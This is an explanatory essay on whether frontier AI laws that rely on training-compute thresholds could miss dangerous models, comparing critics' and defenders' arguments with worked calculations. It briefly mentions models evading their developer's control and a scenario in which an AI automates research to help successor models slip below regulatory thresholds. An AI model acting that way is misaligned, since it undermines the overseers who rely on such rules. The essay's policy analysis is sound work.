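# Could AI Rules Based on Training Compute Miss a Change in How AI Is Built?

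## How training compute decides which AI models are regulated

Frontier AI regulation applies to the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on most subjects. Since 2024, the European Union and three US states have adopted such laws. Their legislators feared that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, or escape its developer's control. Most AI models pose no such danger, so each law needs a way to identify the few that might. All four laws use training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. The three state laws also consider the developer's revenue.

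Regulators use training compute as a proxy for danger because compute is easy to measure and danger is not. The two have tended to rise together, since developers have mostly made models more capable by training them with more compute. If a developer found a way to reach the same capability with less training compute, a dangerous model could fall below the legal threshold, and the rule would give officials no reason to examine it.

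### What training compute measures

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it text cut into short pieces called tokens, and a program adjusts the parameters to make the network better at predicting the next token. This process consists of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

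The usual estimate needs only two facts about a model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. The network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. A second pass, backwards through the network, works out how to adjust the parameters. It takes about twice as much computation, which adds four more operations per parameter. The formula leaves out some smaller computations. For designs that use only part of the network on each token, it should include only the parameters in use, not the total. The estimate is accurate enough to show which side of a legal threshold a model is on, unless the model is close to it.

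Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens). That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 36% of California's threshold of 10^26. Making both the model and its training data two-thirds larger would bring the total to 10^26.

Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide for both methods. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. If a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and they achieve 40% of that speed, the example model would take about 104 days to train, and a model at 10^26 operations about 289 days. Someone who knows the size of a data centre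 and how long it was busy can therefore roughly check a developer's figure without seeing the model.

There is no agreed standard for which computation to count, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, and most published estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large mass of text. The three state laws also count later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts at a task) and other material modifications. The EU's count is also cumulative and includes the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data. A model's legal total can therefore be higher than its published estimate. None of the four counts inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer its users.

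### The thresholds now in law

The EU's AI Act sets the lower threshold. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its provider shows otherwise. Models with such capabilities are classified as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

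The figure creates only a presumption. A provider above the line may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission may designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The model must also be general-purpose, for which the Commission's guidelines use a much lower indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP together with an ability to generate language, images or video. A model that only plays chess or only forecasts the weather is not covered, however much compute its developer used.

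California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, dates from 29 September 2025. Under its text, as archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation under *California SB 53* (2025), a foundation model counts as a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, whether on whole numbers or in floating point. The statute defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started training one intending to use that much compute.

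New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The original had also required that the compute cost at least $100 million, and it had covered models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* recounts that the amendment replaced both provisions with California's wording. The loss of the distillation clause matters because the EU includes the original model's compute in a distilled model's total, as Technology’s Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

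Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law differs from the other two state laws mainly by requiring an annual independent audit.

| Law | Compute line | Revenue test | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk presumed | None | Duties apply from 2 August 2025 |
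| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for "large" developers | Enacted 29 September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | Same | Amended 27 March 2026, effective 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 operations | Same | Signed 6 July 2026, effective 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |

The revenue test applies only to developers who are already over the compute line. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the substantive requirements in the state laws apply only to this group. In California, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any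 assessments of risk from its internal use of its models. A frontier developer with less revenue must produce a much less detailed report, covering items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows civil penalties only against large frontier developers, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

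The test uses last year's revenue, which is a poor measure of what a company can afford to train this year. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors and nothing to sell yet could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and have to file only the thin report. A subsidiary of a large corporation would have to do more, because the test includes its affiliates' revenue.

The figure of 10^26 is older than any of these statutes. It comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* calls the order the first living example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked it when he took office in January 2025, but state legislation was already using the figure by then, and a draft federal bill now uses it too. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, sees no strong technical basis for it.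 No model on the market had crossed 10^26 when the order was issued, and the first to do so was Grok 3, in February 2025. Models reached the EU's lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, sooner. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level by June 2025, from 12 developers, the earliest being GPT-4 in March 2023.

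### Why lawmakers chose compute

The Commission's guidelines explain why the EU started with training compute rather than a model's capabilities. General-purpose models have so many abilities and uses that the Commission judged a precise list of qualifying capabilities unworkable. Training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of its training data into a single number that a provider can estimate fairly easily. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable one for now.

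A developer also knows early how much compute a model will use, because it has to plan a large training run and reserve the chips in advance. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, notes that providers can therefore tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will. A capability test can't give this early notice because it requires a model to test.

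A compute threshold also exempts universities and small companies without a separate exemption, because they do not spend enough on one model to reach it. In early 2025 the Commission estimated that training a model at 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of euros. At the same price per operation, 10^26 FLOP would cost hundreds of millions. California's legislature stated this aim in its findings, which refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". When state officials review the law's definitions each year, they must aim for tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

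Most of these advantages concern how the rule is run. The rule is connected to danger only through the correlation between compute and capability, which is looser than one might assume from such a precise threshold. More compute lowers a model's prediction error quite smoothly, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes, but particular abilities arrive unevenly. During the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores then rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. Even so, nobody could have predicted from the compute total alone what the model would be able to do. The article recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and setting up a way to update it.

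### What it would mean to be blindsided

A missed model is one that has the dangerous capability a rule targets but falls outside the rule. The danger in the state laws is a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A model that could do one of these things after 5 × 10^25 operations of training would be a missed model under the California, New York and Illinois laws, but not under the EU's rules.

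The rules can also cover a model only partly. If a developer uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model but has less than $500 million in revenue, the state learns that the model exists but little about its risks. In the EU, the Commission can still act on a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, but only after somebody discovers that it is dangerous.

T is the legal threshold, and C is the smallest amount of training compute with which anyone could, at a given date, produce a model with the dangerous capability. As long as C is above T, the rule covers every dangerous model. Once C falls below T, a developer can train a dangerous model with an amount of compute between the two, and the rule will miss it. Regulators can learn the value of C only after someone has trained a model and someone has tested it.

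C can fall slowly, along a trend that researchers can measure. This is called drift, and it gradually makes a fixed threshold a worse match for the danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held for dangerous capabilities, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the American threshold, would need only 10^25, the European threshold, in about two and a half years. Drift also happens in the other direction, as ordinary models grow past a fixed threshold. According to the Center for Data Innovation, Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed before SB 53, feared a fixed threshold would both catch routine development and miss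 smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through efficient training.

Drift may last for years without harm if no one trains a dangerous model in the gap or if officials adjust the threshold in time. Surprise happens when a missed model appears before the threshold has been changed, so it depends on how fast C falls compared with how fast officials can change T. The Commission can amend its figure, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but both processes take time. Officials are blindsided, in the sense that matters for these laws, when a dangerous model already exists, perhaps with millions of users, and they have received no notice of it under the rule.

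There are three routes by which this could happen, and they differ in how much warning they give.

Developers learn to get the same capability out of less training compute, through better data, better algorithms or distillation from a stronger model. In its comments on California's draft report on frontier AI policy, the research institute LawAI argued that such improvements may mean that some models below a compute threshold should also be regulated. These improvements mostly make a threshold outdated gradually, but they can still surprise regulators if several arrive together or if the threshold goes unchanged for too long.

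**A new method or architecture** could mean that training compute no longer tracks capability as it did when legislators picked the threshold. A new architecture, or network structure, might learn far more from each operation. A new method might shift computation to a stage the law does not count. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, already do this in part. The Center for Data Innovation notes that much of their compute goes into answering each query. Such a change could be a discontinuity, a jump well beyond what the earlier trend would have predicted. Past trends in efficiency would then be a poor guide to when C will cross the threshold.

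In this case, the developer who gets there is an entrant that nobody was watching, which can cause trouble even if C does not fall. The entrant may train above 10^26 operations but escape the heavier duties because its revenue is too low, or it may not report, in which case officials have to find out some other way. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, argues that small entities can build models as capable, and potentially as risky, as those of large developers. It has an interest in saying so, since large companies bear duties that their smaller rivals escape. But California's legislature accepted much the same point in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

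The routes can also combine. The hardest case for a compute threshold is an unknown developer that uses a new method and falls below both the compute and revenue thresholds. No established company would have published a risk assessment of anything similar.

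## The case that compute thresholds will miss dangerous models

The most thorough argument against compute thresholds dates from July 2024, before any of the three state laws. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold fixed in law will probably end up at the wrong level. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, then ran the research lab of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses.

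She does not object to thresholds in general. Speed limits, blood-alcohol limits and the birth weights below which hospitals give infants extra care all work because what they measure behaves much the same from one year to the next. But a given amount of training compute produces better models over time, because developers keep learning to clean their data, distil larger models and train models to follow instructions, all of which improve a model with little or no extra training compute.

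Much of her evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. Over two years, the average score of the best models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to about 77%. Some small models also beat far larger ones. Aya 23, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion.

These comparisons are weaker than they look because they count parameters rather than compute, and a developer can train a small model on far more text. By the usual formula, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training a 180-billion-parameter model on about 670 billion. Another weakness is that the leaderboard tests general knowledge and reasoning, and a model could improve a lot at those without becoming much more useful to someone building a weapon.

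Hooker's argument is stronger on how hard it is to predict particular abilities from compute. Code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have been erratic, and many scaling laws, the formulas researchers use for such forecasts, are based on fewer than 100 models. To justify a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26, someone would have to show that dangerous abilities start around there. Hooker found no such justification in any of the policies that used those figures.

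Hooker's best concrete example is the second, lower threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, set at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. By mid-2024 a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had used six times that much compute, and Hooker saw no sign that such models were riskier than their predecessors. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Galactica-120B, a model for scientific text, could already work with such sequences but probably would not have counted as biological. However, nobody showed that any of the models outside the threshold was dangerous.

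Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy brief based largely on Hooker's essay, adds that a capable model is not necessarily risky, because risk also depends on the training data, the safety training and the setting in which people use the model. Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage alone, regardless of whether the power goes to a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. This is a good objection to using compute thresholds to address harms such as bias, misinformation or mistakes in a hospital, but the frontier laws do not target those harms. How most customers use a model matters less if it can give expert help with a biological weapon.

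Cohere has a commercial interest in the rules legislators adopt, since it would have to comply with them. It isn't obvious which rules would serve that interest, because a legislator who took the brief seriously might well decide to scrutinize small, efficient models more closely, including Cohere's own.

### The SB 1047 veto

Within three months, on 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom made this argument in vetoing SB 1047, which would have required developers of large models to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

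The letter names no such model and does not explain how one would come about. The word "specialized" matters, though, because California's current law covers only general-purpose models. A narrow model that designed pathogens would fall outside the law at any amount of compute, so lowering the threshold would not help.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 partly addressed Newsom's worry. According to *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a blog post on the amendments, that draft also covered any model likely to match what 10^26 operations would have achieved in 2024, so a developer who reached that performance with a tenth of the compute would still have had to comply. Legislators then removed the clause and required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. LawAI points out that the final bill also had almost no mechanism for updating its definitions.

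Newsom's veto message is poor evidence that California rejected compute as a trigger, because exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses 10^26 again. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had added a revenue test to the bill, then set at $100 million, to spare smaller start-ups. That made the bill even less likely to cover the small developers his letter had worried about. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so he may have found a crude threshold more acceptable when less depended on it.

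### The argument step by step

Put together, the critics' reasoning goes like this:

1. Legislators care about danger and use training compute as a proxy for it.
2. Compute is expensive, so developers and researchers keep looking for ways to get more capability from less of it.
3. A law that imposes costs above a certain amount of compute gives developers another reason to do so.
4. The proxy therefore weakens just below the threshold, where officials most need it to separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

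Almost everyone accepts that compute is only a proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that the law often uses proxies, but they object to this one because it degrades. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds but concedes that they are insufficient by themselves, calling them "one tool among many". The critics' argument is stronger against the three state laws, because those laws have no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a model that falls below its threshold.

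Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the claim about cost in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an April 2024 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He compared compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks according to their capital. Few banks will shrink to escape regulation because they generally want to grow, whereas no developer wants a bigger compute bill. Ball's examples include a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year after GPT-4's release, with about one-eighteenth of the parameters, and a method from the Japanese company Sakana AI that merged existing open models into a better one with very little new computation.

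Ball is right about the pressure to economize, but a developer that learns to train more efficiently can use the compute it saves to train a better model instead of a smaller one, as the leading developers mostly have. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an October 2024 reply to the critics, notes that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. By late 2026 the leading models were trained with roughly 10^27 FLOP, a figure from EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), which reports the views of David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. If a new dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with that much compute, every existing threshold covers the model. But if someone else then reproduces the capability with less than a tenth of the compute,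 their model would fall below the American threshold.

Step two is therefore much more convincing about followers than about the first developer to arrive. This limits the argument but does not defeat it, because a biological weapon is just as deadly if a follower's model helped make it.

The law probably creates little extra incentive at present. Few companies would redesign a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid California's paperwork or New York's fines. The incentive would be stronger under a law with heavy liability or a licensing requirement, and for a developer that expected to finish only slightly above the threshold.

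Such a developer could also choose a convenient way to count its compute wherever a statute leaves the method open. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a developer should count the compute from a failed run twice when it restarts from an earlier point, and whether it should count compute used to test a technique that did not improve the model. Hooker cites Goodhart's law here, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target.

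The critics have one good piece of evidence for the last step. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. In another essay, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional), Ball argues that the bill would probably have covered neither, although it was meant for the next generation of frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that o3-mini, released a few months after the full-size o1, matched that model in mathematics and coding and probably also used fewer than 10^26 operations.

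These models show that capability can jump without training compute crossing the threshold. But nobody has demonstrated that o1-mini or o3-mini had any of the dangerous abilities listed in the state laws, so they don't show that the threshold has missed a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan say only that such models may have "somewhat dangerous capabilities". Regulators were also unlikely to overlook the developer, OpenAI.

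### Drift, surprise and harmless models

The critics all expect thresholds to fail, but in different ways. Most of their evidence concerns drift, and Ball's April 2024 essay is almost entirely about it. Ball thinks officials have two bad options. If they raise the threshold to follow the largest models, smaller developers will soon reach today's capabilities while staying below it. If they leave it unchanged, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

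Predictions of unexpected changes in AI rest on fewer examples. Hooker argues that a new architecture could make any existing threshold irrelevant, just as convolutional networks for images in 2012 and transformers for language in 2017 upset earlier expectations about scale. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that users could make a model below the threshold as capable as those above it by using more compute to generate its answers. MIRI wants to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but its *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also considers the concern that capability could grow without extra training compute.

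Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a more troubling scenario, in which a developer uses a regulated model to automate its research, the model finds a far more efficient architecture, and the developer trains the next model below the threshold. If the new model finds an even better architecture, the process could repeat faster than officials can revise the threshold.

| Critic | Drift | Surprise | Harmless models covered |
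|---|---|---|---|
| Hooker | Small models keep improving | A new architecture | Biological models above 10^23 |
| Cohere | Better data and optimization | No specific forecast | Large models that pose no extra risk |
| Ball, in Hyperdimensional | Falling compute needs | New methods such as o1's | Much of the industry, if the line stays put |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Reinforcement learning that needs less compute | AI that discovers cheaper architectures | Models behind the frontier |
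| Newsom | Not discussed | Dangerous small or specialized models | Basic uses of large systems |

As the last column suggests, a critic can consistently complain that a threshold misses dangerous models and also catches harmless ones, because a bad proxy makes both mistakes. But officials can't fix both by moving the threshold. If they lower it to catch more dangerous models, they will also cover more harmless ones, and raising it has the opposite effect.

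Some prominent opponents of low thresholds object mainly to the burden on harmless models, which is a separate concern from whether officials will miss dangerous ones. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks says that a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Appenzeller and Perault make a similar complaint for the start-up investor Andreessen Horowitz in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (2025), arguing that faster computers will bring ever smaller developers over any fixed threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan grant that this wider coverage reduces the risk of missing the most powerful models.

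### What would refute the argument

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts about 98 statements and found them divided over what role training compute should play.

Critics seldom give dates or amounts, and without them the claim that a threshold will someday miss a dangerous model is nearly impossible to disprove. A more testable claim would be that after a dangerous capability appears in a model above the threshold, somebody will reproduce it in a model below the threshold before officials change the rule.

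To test this, evaluators would have to give models on both sides of the threshold the same tests for the dangers that the state laws name. If models below the threshold kept failing for years after larger ones had passed, the critics would be wrong about danger, even if small models kept improving on general benchmarks. Hooker's own essay gives a reason to think this could happen. She reports that extra scale mostly helps a model learn rare material in its training data, and expert knowledge of weapons is probably rare. Small models might therefore catch up on ordinary tasks much sooner than on dangerous ones. But she also notes that a user can give a small model specialist documents after training, which would shrink the larger models' advantage.

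The claim about incentives is easier to check. If developers are avoiding the rules, an unusually large number of models should have training totals just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Without a cluster below either threshold, the laws are probably not changing how developers train.

The prediction of a sudden jump is the hardest to refute, because years of steady progress cannot rule one out. A jump would seem less threatening if new methods kept appearing first at companies that already trained above the threshold, and if those methods worked best at large scale. No missed model is known so far, but that is only weak evidence against the critics, because the state laws do not require anyone to test models below the threshold.

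## The case that training compute is still the best first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of the critics' facts but disagree about what a threshold is for. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argue that thresholds should be used only to select models for closer examination, and that developers' obligations should then depend on tests of those models. The August 2024 version of their paper is partly a reply to Hooker. They think she misdescribed the rules she criticized, because President Biden's order and the EU's AI Act already used compute mainly as a first filter.

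### A filter before a test

Heim and Koessler want crude proxies such as training compute to trigger only duties that are fairly cheap and that officials can later lift. When a model's training compute passes a threshold, rules can reasonably require its developer to notify officials, test the model and assess its risks. Rules can also require a precaution such as tighter security around the model's parameters, if the developer may drop it once tests show that the model is harmless. Lasting restrictions should depend on what the model can do. Heim and Koessler compare this approach to that of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

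By this standard, the existing laws look better than critics suggest, because providers can contest the EU's presumption and the state laws mostly require disclosure.

A first filter can flag some harmless models, since each false alarm leads only to some testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because nobody then has to test it. This argument therefore greatly weakens the complaint that a compute threshold catches harmless models, but not the complaint that it misses dangerous ones.

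Heim and Koessler's partial answer is that most AI law should not depend on compute. Civil liability, criminal law, and rules on discrimination, privacy and copyright would still cover a small model. But liability and prosecution come after the harm, which is too late if the harm is from a biological weapon.

### Why compute rather than something else

Heim and Koessler list six advantages of training compute. It rises with risk and with the developer's spending, it is easy to measure and hard to evade, developers know it before training, and outsiders can check it.

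They acknowledge that the claim about risk is the weakest. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and the danger from a capability also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

The case for training compute is stronger on measurement. In 2025, Heim, Alexander Erben, Max Negele and Jaime Sevilla wrote another study called *Training Compute Thresholds* for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It is one of six outside studies that the Joint Research Centre (2025) released to inform how officials apply the AI Act. Erben and colleagues report that the parameter formula and the hardware calculation usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the parameter formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a much more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

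A compute threshold is hard to evade because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a worse model. By contrast, the developer could make a model fail a capability test on purpose and lose nothing. Better algorithms can also keep a capable model below the threshold, but Heim and Koessler regard them as ordinary progress, not evasion. Although that is fair to developers, officials still miss a dangerous model if it falls below the threshold.

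Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for outside checks in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but large-scale training takes thousands of specialized chips, a large data centre and a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can make the chips. They estimate that roughly one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was an AI chip for data centres, so officials could monitor those chips without monitoring ordinary computers. Cloud companies also record chip-hours to bill their customers, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* points out that those records would let someone calculate a customer's total operations.

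This could help officials find a developer who trains a large model and does not report it. But Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act authorizes officials to demand cloud companies' data. Small training runs are also much less conspicuous. A run of 10^24 FLOP would keep 1,000 chips busy for about a month if each chip achieved 40% of 10^15 operations per second.

Heim and Koessler also made a first-pass ranking of 11 possible measures. They rated training compute only "medium" for correlation with risk, below the "medium to high" they gave capability tests. Compute came out ahead because it scored high on ease of measurement, resistance to evasion, outside verification and correlation with cost, and because developers know it before a model exists. These ratings are judgements, and others might score the measures differently. Still, they show that even compute's defenders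 prefer it mainly for its timing and convenience.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds* adds a legal reason not to start with capability tests. Evaluators who use different methods can reach different conclusions about the same model and so disagree about whether the law applies to it.

### What the defenders concede

In 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1-preview, Heim and Koessler acknowledged that a new approach might replace deep learning, the training of large neural networks that all the leading models rely on, or that pretraining might come to matter less. They expected any such change to be gradual. They recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. They knew that improvements after pretraining could take little compute yet help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, and suggested that regulators could allow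 a margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements.

Erben and colleagues concede more, writing that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability has weakened because developers now also improve models by letting them reason longer, training them on other models' output and having them learn from their own attempts. They also write that "algorithmic breakthroughs tend to occur suddenly rather than incrementally". That is hard to reconcile with the earlier forecast of gradual change, although Heim is an author of both.

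They describe two ways in which compute thresholds could fail:

- Developers might keep an old pretrained model and improve it with techniques that need little compute. Its capability would rise while its compute total barely moved. Lowering the threshold would not fix this, because it would bring in a flood of other models and still fail to pick out the most capable. The study saw no sign of this happening.
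- Algorithms might improve faster than developers add compute, so that even the most capable models needed less of it. The study considers this the more pressing problem, partly because experiments to measure efficiency at the largest scale cost too much.

Their answer is to use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time, rather than to mark a fixed level of capability. They recommend raising the EU's figure to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, and they suggest it could stay at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The compute used for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the threshold would keep rising too.

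This deals with Ball's worry that a fixed threshold would eventually cover much of the industry. But the rule would also miss, by design, models from developers who trail the leaders. A developer could train a copy of the best model from two years earlier, with the same amount of compute, and fall outside the rule without discovering anything new. That is acceptable only if new dangers reliably appear in the leaders' models first, and if officials learn enough from those models to prepare for everyone else's.

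### Efficiency gains help the leaders too

The main argument for expecting new dangers among the leaders comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They start from what a developer spends:

compute = f_h(spending)

performance = f_a(compute) = f_a(f_h(spending))

Here f_h is the number of operations that a given sum buys, and f_a is the performance that training algorithms get from those operations. Both improve over time, so the same money buys a better model each year. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

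Cheaper chips bring more developers above a legal compute threshold, while better algorithms can bring them back below it.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of an efficiency gain. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of spending buys more performance, so every developer can build more capable models, including the one that spends the most. Critics of thresholds mostly talk about the access effect, but an algorithm that helps a small company match last year's best model should also help the largest company surpass it. If so, large developers will usually be the first to encounter new capabilities, including dangerous ones.

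Suppose that a dangerous capability currently takes 10^26 FLOP of training compute. The leading developer can use just over that amount to train one model, and a new entrant can use a hundredth as much, or just over 10^24. Training methods then become ten times more efficient for both developers, which takes about two and a half years if efficiency doubles every nine months.

| Time | Compute the capability needs | Leader | Entrant |
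|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^26 FLOP | Reaches the capability | Has a hundredth of what it needs |
| 2.5 years, after a tenfold gain | 10^25 FLOP | Can do what would have taken 10^27 at the start | Has a tenth of what it needs |
| 5 years, after a second tenfold gain | 10^24 FLOP | Can do what would have taken 10^28 at the start | Reaches the capability |

The tenfold gain in efficiency is not enough for the entrant, which needs a second one to close a hundredfold gap with the leader. Closing that gap takes 6.6 doublings of efficiency, so officials have about five years of warning between the leader's model and the entrant's if efficiency doubles every nine months, but only 20 months if it doubles every three.

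The entrant's model uses about 10^24 FLOP, far below both the American and the European thresholds, so the rule doesn't cover it even if events go as Pilz and colleagues expect. The rule alerts officials to the danger when the leader encounters it, and they have to use that warning to prepare for later developers whom the rule doesn't cover.

Five years is also on the high side, for two reasons. First, if the entrant also quadrupled its compute every year, roughly as fast as the largest training runs have grown, it would reach the capability in two years. Second, some developers will have more compute than this entrant but less than the leader. One that could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP would need efficiency to double only once, so it could train a dangerous model below the American threshold nine months after the leader did.

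The warning is somewhat longer if the leading models are well above the threshold. They are now at roughly 10^27 FLOP, so a capability that needed all of that compute would take two and a half years to come within reach of a developer below 10^26. But a leader that makes a big jump in scale may overshoot the compute a capability needs. If the capability needed only 2 × 10^26, the warning would again be nine months.

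### What the argument depends on

The argument works only if the leading developer benefits from efficiency gains, extra scale keeps improving models, the rule covers that developer, and somebody uses the warning.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that every developer gets each efficiency gain. They then argue that in reality the gains favour the leaders, who can hire more researchers, design their own chips and keep their methods secret. OpenAI, for example, published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. The argument is plausible as a general pattern, but a single exception could surprise a regulator. In the example, the leader has a hundred times the entrant's compute. An entrant with a secret tenfold improvement in efficiency would still fall short of the capability, while one with a hundredfold improvement would reach it at the same time as the leader.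 With a larger improvement, the entrant could get there first, using a model below every threshold, before officials had seen any model with that capability. The leader's advantage in compute therefore offers real protection, but how much depends on how often outsiders make discoveries that large.

Sharing a discovery doesn't always preserve the warning either. Suppose the capability had needed 10^27 FLOP, more than either developer had available, and one published method then cut this by a factor of 1,000. Both could train a dangerous model straight away. The leader's model would probably be better, but officials would have no time to respond to it before the other developer had one too. The argument therefore holds for steady progress and for jumps that are small compared with the leader's advantage, but not for very large jumps.

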